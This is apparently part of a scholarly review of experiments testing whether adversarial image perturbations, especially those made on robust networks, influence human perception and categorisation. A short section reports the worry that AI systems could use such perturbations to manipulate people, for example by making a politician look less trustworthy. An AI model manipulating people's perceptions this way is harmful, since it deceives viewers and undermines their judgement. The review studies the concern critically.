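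Neither paper settles how people respond to subtle perturbations. The patches, textures and altered digits were all visible. The digits, which are the closest to ordinary adversarial images, produced one of the smallest gains over chance. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda that a network labelled "gibbon", and attributed this to the limits of the eye. Dujmović and colleagues replied that poor acuity can't be the main explanation for adversarial images in general, because networks also fail after obvious changes of colour or pose that people see and disregard. That is a good answer for those attacks, but it leaves open whether changing an image by a few brightness steps affects people.

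### Choosing between two versions of a picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 with no time limit. On each trial, an online participant saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object gave no reason to prefer either. Each experiment had between 389 and 396 participants, and each participant completed 96 trials plus eight easy checks, such as a clean dog beside a clean cat. The researchers excluded people who failed these checks.

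The researchers computed the perturbations against six networks at once. At each step of the attack, they rotated, shrank and shifted the image at random so that the perturbation would still work on screens of different sizes and from different angles. Three experiments used the same basic task but different pairs of images.

| Experiment | The two versions | Question | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
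|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to raise the networks' "cat" score, and the same cat perturbed to lower it | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks: which looks more like a truck? | 5 to 7 points |

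The table uses cats as the example, but the experiments covered several classes, and the bias was reliable for each of them. The figures are averages over the four perturbation sizes, and in all three experiments the bias grew as the perturbations got larger.

Experiment 2 uses the most natural question, but one perturbation might sharpen the cat while the other blurs it. A person who prefers sharp pictures would then appear to agree with the networks. Experiment 3 removes most of that difference by using the same perturbation in both versions, mirrored in one of them. The mirrored perturbation no longer follows the object's outlines, so the two versions can still look different. In a separate test, people found the unmirrored version more distorted, though the researchers report that this doesn't explain the choices.

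Experiment 4 has the best control, because people can score above 50% only if their choice depends on the question. Someone who picks the sharper or less distorted version whatever the question would average 50%. If that version is the one perturbed towards "cat", for example, they would agree with the networks when asked about cats and disagree when asked about trucks. However, the task was strange. People had to decide, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted that in different ways.

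Even Experiment 4 doesn't show that the perturbation suggests a cat in particular. All four pairs set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. A perturbation that only added furry texture or removed straight edges could push people towards choosing the animal in each pair. Pairs such as cat and dog would have tested for a more specific effect.

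Veerabadran and colleagues checked several other explanations. Perturbations that stood out more, according to a version of the structural similarity measure, did not produce a larger bias. In Experiment 4, the bias did not seem to come from a few unusual images. Across all three experiments, images that produced a larger bias in people also tended to produce one in a network outside the attacked group, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29. Each image received only about 24 judgements, so its measured bias had a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Such noisy measurements would probably produce a weak correlation even if people and the network responded to similar things.

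### What a bias of two points means

With perturbations of size 2/255, people in Experiment 4 chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human bias was small but statistically reliable in all three experiments at this size, which is one brightness step above the level that Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed.

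The effect at 2/255 is far too small to see in one person. If the 96 trials were split evenly among the four sizes, each participant made 24 choices at 2/255, and a rate of 52% means about 12.5 predicted choices instead of the 12 expected by chance. Most people's scores would vary by more than that by chance alone. But the 389 participants together made about 9,300 choices at this size, which reduces the standard error to about half a percentage point, so the excess of two points is nearly four standard errors.

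*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants didn't feel the influence and typically thought they were choosing arbitrarily. One would expect this if internal noise in the visual system hid the signal on any one viewing. It also fits fMRI evidence that early visual cortex responds differently to adversarial perturbations and random noise.

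Converting both rates to $d'$, here the difference in "cat" evidence between the two versions relative to the noise, gives a rough way to compare people with the network:

$$d'_{\text{people}}=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.52)\approx0.07,\qquad d'_{\text{network}}=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.853)\approx1.48.$$

On this scale, the network's response was about 20 times as strong as people's. The comparison is loose because people's choices vary partly because of noise in the brain, while the network's output varies only from one image to another.

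A bias in this task is also different from a misclassification. To choose between two omelettes, a person only has to find slightly more evidence of a cat in one than in the other. To call an omelette a cat, the person would need more evidence of a cat than of an omelette:

$$\underbrace{s_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta_1)>s_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta_2)}_{\text{chooses version 1 as more like a cat}}\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \underbrace{s_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta_1)>s_{\text{omelette}}(x+\delta_1)}_{\text{calls version 1 a cat}} .$$

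Here $s$ is the strength of the evidence for a class, $x$ is the photograph, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two perturbations. When both versions contain almost no evidence of a cat, a tiny change can reverse the first inequality without coming close to reversing the second. Veerabadran and colleagues confirmed this by asking people to classify single images. The participants made relatively few mistakes, even with perturbations of size 16/255.

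The results therefore do not show that people are as fragile as networks, but they count against the strict version of the non-robust-features theory, which predicts that people would show no preference in Experiment 4.

### Convolutional and attention-based networks

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether some networks produce perturbations that influence people more. They compared convolutional networks with attention-based ones (transformers). Both groups were trained on the same data and had similar ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%).

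They first repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each type of network separately. People chose in the predicted direction on 51.5% of trials with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the transformers. Both rates were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph side by side and chose which looked more like a particular class. Both versions had a perturbation of 16/255 aimed at that class, one from each type of network. Participants preferred the transformers' version by 10 to 13 percentage points, a much larger effect than in any of the other comparisons.

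Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that transformers may represent images more as people do. In test images where shape and texture conflicted, their transformers chose the shape over the texture 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Perturbations made on the transformers also contained more clear edges, often along the outlines of objects. Of two images, people were slightly more likely to choose the one whose perturbation had more edges (a correlation of 0.16).

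Experiment 5 lacks the control that makes Experiment 4 persuasive. It asked only about the class that both perturbations were aimed at, so someone who preferred the version with more visible structure would have chosen the transformers' image whatever the question. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but not a general preference for clear edges. In the repeat of Experiment 4, where such preferences cancel out, the transformers' advantage was only one point. The large margin in Experiment 5 may therefore reflect how noticeable the perturbations were more than how closely the networks resemble human vision.

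The success of both types of network shows that the bias doesn't depend on a convolutional design, which was partly inspired by the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks share a sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, beyond simple properties such as average brightness. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that their retinal blurring helped perturbations transfer to people, based on how one perturbed image of a cat looked with and without it, but Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit. The shared sensitivity would also explain why imitating the eye made little difference.

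Elsayed and colleagues' demonstration with that cat also suggested that attacking more networks at once makes a perturbation look more like its target. Menn and colleagues' account predicts this, but a picture for readers to judge is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the number of networks and measures people's choices.

### Could someone exploit the bias?

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make them look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues added that even a weak effect could matter if someone applied it automatically to a very large number of viewers. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, presented the later results as a reason to worry about AI systems that manipulate people.

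The experiments give only limited support for this concern. They involved visible categories such as cats and bottles, and Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attack could target trustworthiness or an emotional response. Participants also compared two versions of an image directly, whereas someone who sees a politician's photograph in the news sees only one version and has many other reasons for their opinion of the politician.

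### Why people respond so much less than networks

Inattention explains little of the gap between 52% and 85.3%. Participants who aren't looking choose correctly about half the time, which pulls the average towards 50%. But participants would have had to ignore the pictures on about 94% of trials to lower a true rate of 85.3% to 52%, and the easy checks would have excluded anyone who did.

Veerabadran and colleagues propose four more important differences between people and the networks:

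- People learn from a much richer environment than collections of labelled photographs. The researchers cite two studies in which networks trained on more data were more robust.
- People use vision for many purposes, while these networks learned only to classify. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it harder to attack on each one.
- People perceive a scene as separate objects arranged in depth. Most classifiers represent this structure only implicitly, if at all, and networks designed to represent it have shown some gains in robustness.
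- The visual cortex has many connections within and back between its areas, while standard classifiers pass information in one direction. Some networks with such connections have also proved more robust.

These proposals come from other research on networks, and none of the experiments on people tests them. The results with unlimited viewing time don't clearly favour feedback over the other explanations, because participants still showed a bias and the studies with brief flashes used much larger perturbations.

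The attack may also explain part of the gap between people and the comparison network. Both faced a transfer attack, in which the perturbations were computed on a different network, but the comparison network had far more in common with that source network than any person does, as in Gaziv and colleagues' comparison. The choice of source network can also matter greatly for people, since perturbations computed on robust networks affect their answers far more strongly than those computed on ordinary networks.

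## Experiments showing people perturbations made on robust networks

Perturbations made on a robust network look different from those made on an ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on both kinds of network with budgets far above those used in adversarial training. For example, they allowed changes of up to 40 in L2 distance to ImageNet photographs, although they had trained the robust network with a budget of 1. The ordinary network's perturbations made the original picture look noisy, while the robust network's added recognisable parts of another animal, and the result could often pass for a picture of that animal.

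### Why these perturbations look like objects

A robust network relies less on non-robust features, so the changes that fool it are more likely to be ones people recognise. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial classification problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

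Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single faint feature agrees with the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours the average. An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier relies on $x_1$ and is right 95% of the time. To fool it, the attacker has to push $x_1$ past zero, which takes a change of more than 1, about 17 times as large as the 0.06 shift. This change also replaces the strongest evidence for one label with evidence for the other.

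Tsipras and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have it both ways in this problem. If $x_1$ is right with probability $p$, a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the attacker may shift each feature by 2η. With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can keep at most 19% accuracy under attack.

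The example relies on the assumption that the strong feature is the one people would notice. Tsipras and colleagues judged their pictures by eye, and it was still unknown whether the pictures would change what people reported.

### The nine-way experiment

Gaziv and colleagues tested this in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, which they first called "wormholes". They used the nine broad ImageNet categories from Tsipras and colleagues: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used four ResNet-50s to make the perturbations, and these differed only in their adversarial training. One had none, and the others were trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

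The 119 online participants saw each picture, about 6 degrees wide, for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine labelled buttons with no time limit. The original category was always one of the options, so people could choose it if they still saw that animal. Participants received feedback only on unperturbed pictures, so they could not learn the right answers for perturbed ones.

Some wrong answers come from people who aren't paying attention. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers mixed in plain circles and triangles, which an attentive person should always name correctly. If a participant guesses at random on a share γ of trials, the corrected probability of choosing a category is

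$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/9}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured one. The average γ was only 4.9%, so the correction makes little difference.

| Change to the picture, up to an L2 norm of 30 | What people reported |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% wrong |
| Random noise | 13.4% wrong |
| Made on the ordinary network | Almost no effect |
| Made on the robust network (budget 3), away from the original category | About 90% no longer chose the original category |
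| Made on the same robust network, towards a chosen category | About 60% chose that category |
| Part of the way towards a photograph of the chosen category | No increase in choices of that category |

The targeted result shows that the perturbation did more than make the animal unrecognisable, which could have explained the 90% figure on its own. People who can't recognise the animal have no reason to choose the intended category over the other seven wrong ones. Guessing at random among the nine categories would produce the intended answer 11% of the time. On clean pictures, people would choose it only about 1.5% of the time if their 11.6% error rate were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories.

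The effect also occurred with images other than the test photographs. Targeted perturbations succeeded 51% of the time on other photographs of the same categories and 55% of the time on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise raised the success rate to 70%, though the resulting images were unconvincing for some categories. The researchers also targeted new categories, such as koala and octopus, by moving a picture's internal representation towards the average of 60 examples, which worked less well. Perturbations aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, often split people's answers between the two.

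Longer viewing did not protect people from these perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations with an L2 budget of 20 had about the same effect at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues had concluded that people with plenty of time would resist adversarial perturbations, but they had tested only perturbations made on ordinary networks.

The ordinary network's failure here doesn't contradict the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found, because changing the name people give an animal requires a much stronger effect than influencing their choice between two versions of a picture.

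### How much adversarial training helps

The four guides shared an architecture and training photographs, so the experiment isolates the effect of adversarial training. The non-robust-features theory predicts that robust guides will have a larger effect when the perturbations are equal in size. A larger effect is compatible with other theories too, since adversarial training also changes how much a network's features overlap.

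A larger adversarial training budget did not always make a network's perturbations more effective on people. Perturbations made on the network trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective than those made on the network trained at 3, but those made on the network trained at 10 were slightly less efficient. To make people choose the target more than 10% of the time, the network trained at 3 needed a perturbation of about 9, and the network trained at 10 needed about 11. The ordinary network never reached that level within the range tested. Perturbations made on networks trained against L∞ perturbations were also significantly less effective than those made on networks trained against L2 ones.

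Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second robust network of the same type as the guide. This factor of two may reflect how imperfectly the guide models human vision as well as any real difference in robustness, because the second network resembles the guide far more than a person does. Robust networks still disagree with people about some images, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates.

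### Is a perturbation of 30 small?

An L2 budget of 30 is ten times the training budget of the most effective guide. Spread evenly over an image, it would change each pixel value by about 20/255, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants could spot changes of 8/255. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, describes perturbations of size 5, apparently in the L2 norm, as below the detection threshold. A perturbation of 30 is therefore very probably visible, so the experiment doesn't show that invisible changes can make people see a different animal.

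Gaziv and colleagues call a perturbation of size 30 small for other reasons. Random noise of that size barely affects people, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. Moving an image a distance of 30 towards a typical photograph of another animal gives a blend of roughly 77% of the original and 23% of the other picture, and people still report the original animal.

Distance between photographs is a lenient standard for the robust network, though, because most of it comes from differences in background, lighting and position that have little to do with which animal is present. A blend uses most of its L2 budget on those differences, but a skilled painter would not. With an L2 budget of 30, a painter could change every colour value by 0.3 (about 77/255) in a patch of 58 by 58 pixels, which is enough room for a small face. A painter would therefore be a harder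 standard for the robust network to beat than a blend.

If a perturbation replaces a dog's face with a frog's, a participant who answers "frog" may be describing the picture correctly. Tsipras and colleagues took this view of their own pictures. They considered it impossible to train a network to resist perturbations that large, because such perturbations can change the true class. Elsayed and colleagues instead defined an error as any answer that differs from the one given to the clean picture. The data fit both interpretations, but only the second supports the conclusion that the perturbations fooled people.

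### Are human categories stable near every image?

Gaziv and colleagues' results indicate that well-chosen changes of size 30 can change the category a person gives a photograph, while random changes of the same size do not. Many researchers had assumed that any sufficiently small change would leave the category the same. Gaziv and colleagues use "wormhole" to mean a short path through the space of possible images that links two very different categories.

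The results don't show that every photograph has such a path to every category, because the 90% and 60% figures are averages over pictures and people. But the guide may have missed some paths, so the distances are only upper limits on how far away the nearest change of category is. Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise suggests that the true distances could be much shorter, at least for noisy photographs.

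People are still much less sensitive than ordinary networks to the perturbations that researchers can find. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary networks failed almost completely when pixel values changed by at most 1/255, an L2 norm of at most 1.5. People chose the target 10% of the time only once targeted perturbations reached an L2 norm of about 9. The gap between people and robust networks is much smaller, and better guide networks could shrink it further.

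### Making pictures easier to recognise

The same method can strengthen a picture's correct category instead of replacing it. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, altered pictures by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\Big(L_{y}(x+\delta)-\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{c\ne y}L_c(x+\delta)\Big),$$

where $L_y$ is the robust network's score for the correct category $y$, $L_c$ is its score for another category, and $K$ is the number of categories. Setting α to 1 also lowers the scores of the wrong categories, and setting it to 0 leaves them out of the calculation.

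In the first experiment, 62 people classified pictures of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on those altered with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more (average L2 norms of 26 to 106). The network's score for the correct category also helped predict which unaltered pictures people would misclassify.

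Talbot and colleagues then used the network to help beginners learn unfamiliar categories. Participants studied four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue, with feedback after each of 128 training pictures. The first pictures were the easiest according to the network, and perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8 made them easier still. The researchers gradually reduced both kinds of help during training. The final test used 40 new, unaltered pictures chosen at random.

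Accuracy improved on all three tests, and training took 20% to 23% less time. In the moth and skin tasks, where guessing would give 25% accuracy, Talbot and colleagues also tested each kind of help separately.

| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with the strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
| The same method, but in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
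| Easier pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| Easier pictures in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and easier pictures together | 60% | 47% |

Altering the pictures was enough to improve participants' performance on unaltered ones, so the perturbations must have drawn attention to features that distinguish the categories. For example, they enlarged the wing spots of one moth. The improvement is better evidence of shared features than a changed answer to a perturbed picture, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new photographs. But showing easier, unaltered pictures in shuffled order worked about as well, and combining the two methods did not make participants significantly more accurate than the better single methods did.

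Strong alterations can also remove useful variety. They made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, though real ones vary widely. The skin pictures came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the method could pass this bias on to doctors in training. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a related use, in which the perturbations target chosen neurons instead of a person's answer.

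### Pictures that divide observers

Gaziv and colleagues pooled answers across participants and left open whether different people are vulnerable to the same changes. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied individual differences with generated handwritten digits that people might read in two ways. A diffusion model generated each digit from noise while two ordinary classifiers steered it, for example one towards 3 and the other towards 7. In another version, a single classifier steered the image towards equal probabilities for both digits. Neither version used robust networks or a perturbation budget. The diffusion model kept the images looking like handwriting. Without it, people often couldn't recognise them and answered almost at random.

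After excluding inattentive participants, Wei and colleagues had 246 people's answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits. They counted such an image as dividing people if each of the two digits received at least 10% of the answers. Each image had about six answers, so one dissenting answer was usually enough to meet that threshold. The method worked best for digits with similar shapes, such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, and almost never worked for 1 and 8.

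The classifiers' uncertainty predicted human disagreement poorly. For one classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. Training on one person's answers then improved predictions of that person's choices by about 5 percentage points over the version trained on the group's answers.

Wei and colleagues used these personal models to design images for 18 pairs of people, aiming for one person to see one digit and the partner to see the other. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points compared with the earlier images. Among the images that split a pair, the share that did so in the intended direction rose by about 12 points. The second result is better evidence of stable individual differences, because greater ambiguity would also split more pairs but wouldn't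 determine who saw which digit.

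## Whether robust networks sort images as people do

Wei and colleagues searched for images that people classify differently from one another. A similar search can find images that a robust network classifies differently from people, and it is a harder test of the network than showing people its perturbations. If a perturbation turns a dog into a frog for both the network and people, then at least one way of changing a dog image into a frog image works on both. They could still classify many other images differently, and an experimenter who only raises the network's "frog" score may never find those images.

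### Images that a network treats as identical

A robust network has learned to ignore small changes that people ignore, but it could still fail by ignoring changes that people notice. Every classifier has to ignore many changes to an image. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units and a colour image has 150,528 values, so at least 150,016 independent directions of small change leave that layer's activity the same, to a first approximation. For the network to be a good model of human vision, people would have to ignore the same changes.

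Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if an observer can't tell them apart. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks in three steps:

1. Run a photograph $x$ through the network and record the activity $h_k(x)$ at a chosen stage $k$.
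2. Start a new image $x'$ from random noise.
3. Use the gradient to adjust $x'$ until $h_k(x')$ is almost the same as $h_k(x)$.

Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so a match at stage $k$ produces a match at every later stage, including the label. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random training images match each other. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

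Metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks looked much like the original photographs. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages and were close to guessing at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten ordinary networks in the first experiments and with networks that had learned without labels. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognize.

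Feather and colleagues tested five networks made robust by adversarial training, and people recognised each one's metamers more often than those of the matching ordinary network. Training on random noise of the same size did not help. Forcing an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth made them easier to recognise, but not as easy as a robust network's. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of every robust network less well than natural photographs. The 16-way task probably also makes the networks seem more humanlike than they are, since people can beat chance on badly distorted images when they have a short list of answers.

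More robust networks did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 networks, but most of this came from the gap between ordinary and robust networks. Among 25 robust networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, neither of which had adversarial training. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise. The researchers conclude that something in adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself does not.

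Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers of an ordinary network, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. People might have peculiarities too, but no one can make metamers for a person, because that would require access to the activity of their whole visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. That is a fair point about networks, but we can't infer from it how many peculiarities people have.

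### Keeping the answer and changing the image

A metamer fixes the activity of a whole layer. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, fixed only the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", and looked for images that differed from a reference image $x$ as much as possible in other ways. Their search has two aims:

$$\max_{x'} \|h_k(x')-h_k(x)\|_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{x'} |a(x')-a(x)|,$$

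where $a$ is the output unit's response and $k$ is the stage at which the images should differ. An evolutionary algorithm varied the input to an image generator and kept the candidates that best balanced the two aims. When the search maximised the difference in pixel values, it mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference at a middle stage changed texture and colour, and at a deep stage it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

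Twenty-five people sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. The images came from an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one trained at an L2 budget of 3. People recognised the robust network's images more often at all three stages, but the advantage shrank when the search worked on deeper stages, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that L2 adversarial training fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable. Their data support a weaker claim, because the robust network still had an advantage at the deepest stage.

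The images are also a less pure test than metamers. In a check on 77 output units of the robust network, the response was on average 34% lower than for the reference image, so the two images were not equivalent for these units. The generator was also trained on natural pictures, so its images tend to look natural whichever network guides the search. Feather and colleagues avoided such aids because they can hide how far a network's invariances are from people's.

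### Images that two networks label differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced a test that sets networks against each other. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently give it different labels. The simplest score for an image $x$ that model A should label $y_a$ and model B should label $y_b$ is

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\; p_B(y_b\mid x)\},$$

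where $p$ is the probability a model gives to a label. The minimum is high only if both models are confident. Golan and colleagues' models could report several digits in one image, so the full score also required each model to reject the other's label. The search started from noise and changed the pixels to raise the score.

If one model classifies an image as a 3 and another classifies it as a 7, a person's answer can match at most one of them, so every answer counts against at least one model. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct label, which avoids the problem with Gaziv and colleagues' large perturbations, where a person who answers "frog" may be describing the altered picture correctly.

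Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 100 ordinary digits and 720 controversial images, which were images that two models classified differently, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. When one was a network trained against L2 perturbations, the images showed traces of a digit, and people's judgments tended to match that network's classification.

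The model that best predicted people's ratings of digits had learned a separate model of what each digit looks like, and it classified each image as the digit whose model fit it best. It was not adversarially trained. On small colour photographs, the best predictor was a network that combined this approach with ordinary classification. No model fully explained people's answers.

Two robust networks could also disagree about images in which people saw nothing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a later study by Golan, Itay Reznik and two colleagues, points out that such images only indirectly test where the border between two categories lies. A classifier trained to tell dogs from lions is not taught to reject an image that contains neither.

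### Four robust networks and 60 people

For the 2026 study, the researchers chose four ImageNet networks with high robust accuracy. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. All four had trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. To keep the images recognisable, the researchers used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and varied its input instead of the pixels. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the input $u$ that minimised

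$$-\log p_A(y_a\mid x(u))-\log p_B(y_b\mid x(u)),$$

where $x(u)$ is the generated image. This quantity is close to zero only when each network is almost certain of its own assigned label. The search needs only the networks' outputs, so a network can't resist it by hiding its gradients.

The researchers used eight categories, including golden retriever, lion, race car and military plane. The four networks form six pairs, and the eight categories form 56 ordered pairs of labels. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of network pair and label pair, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so each image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two assigned labels without a time limit and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

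| What predicted a person's choice | Which images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Made to divide it from another network | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Made to divide it from another network | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | Made to divide it from another network | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6% |
| The majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
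| Each of the four networks | Made with two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the results in the first four rows. When all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks matched it between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority answer among the other people matched about 93%. On a measure that gives more weight to confident answers, with a scale from −1 to 1, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15. Both scores were reliably above zero, but the transformers' scores were not.

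### What chance agreement means

The two networks behind each image always gave opposite answers, and the participant had to choose one of the two answers. Each choice therefore matched one network and not the other, so the average score of the four networks had to be about 50%. A single network could still have matched nearly all the participants' choices if it had sorted images as people do, and the other three would then have averaged well below 50%.

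The researchers confirmed this with a simulation. They generated artificial human answers from one network's predictions at a time, adding enough variability that the simulated people disagreed as often as real ones. Each network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers generated from its own predictions on images designed to distinguish it from the other three. For the average across all four networks to stay at 50%, the other three would have to average about 38%. In the real experiment, no network scored far above the others.

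The 50% figure is little evidence of how often the networks differ from people on ordinary photographs. Suppose two networks each match people on 99% of photographs and err on different ones. They disagree only where one of them is wrong, so on those photographs each would match people half the time. A search for disagreement between networks shows that mismatches with people exist and that people don't find those images hard to judge, but it doesn't show how common the mismatches are.

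The other 17 networks are a fairer comparison, because the search did not target them. They still agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. This gap is probably somewhat larger than the general difference, because the researchers selected images that divided robust networks without also searching for images that divide people. They accept that if they could target one person's visual system, they might find images that this person sorts differently from everyone else.

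Pairs of the 17 networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. Each robust network therefore seems to differ from people in its own way, as Feather and colleagues found with metamers. If the networks shared a way of sorting images that differed from the human one, they should have agreed with each other more than with people.

The networks' agreement with people was not significantly related to their robust accuracy, their accuracy on clean images, or their size. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% across the 17 networks. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have had to be about 0.5 or more to be significant, so a weak link is still possible.

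One reason may be that adversarial training covers only a small part of the space of images. A change of 4/255 in every value has an L2 length of about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The training keeps a network's label constant close to each photograph but doesn't directly teach it where the boundaries between categories should be. The researchers suggest that classifiers that model what each category looks like might do better, as they did on digits, but no one has tested this with controversial images from ImageNet.

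All 21 networks were trained for the same L∞ threat model. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L2 perturbations influenced people more than those trained against L∞ perturbations, so L2-trained networks might have agreed with people more often. The images were artificial, sometimes ambiguous, and limited to eight categories, and participants couldn't answer "neither". The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these networks sort images more like people do.

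### Evidence that adversarial training helps

Comparisons between robust and ordinary networks are more favourable to adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, by Croce and colleagues (2025), concerns CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. As its title states, robust versions can better measure how similar two images look. However, a network that judges similarity as people do could still place the boundary between dogs and lions somewhere else.

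Another comparison uses video. The frames of a natural video trace a winding path through the space of pixel values, and Olivier Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that the path is straighter in human perception. If $x_t$ is the representation of frame $t$ and $v_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$ is the step that leads to it, the curvature at that point is the angle between one step and the next:

$$c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

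An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 90° means it turns at a right angle. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, averaged this angle over whole videos for many networks. Every robust image classifier had a straighter path near its output than its ordinary counterpart. Most robust classifiers also had a straighter path than the pixels, whereas ordinary classifiers usually had a more curved one. A robust ResNet-50 also gave steadier predictions from frame to frame.

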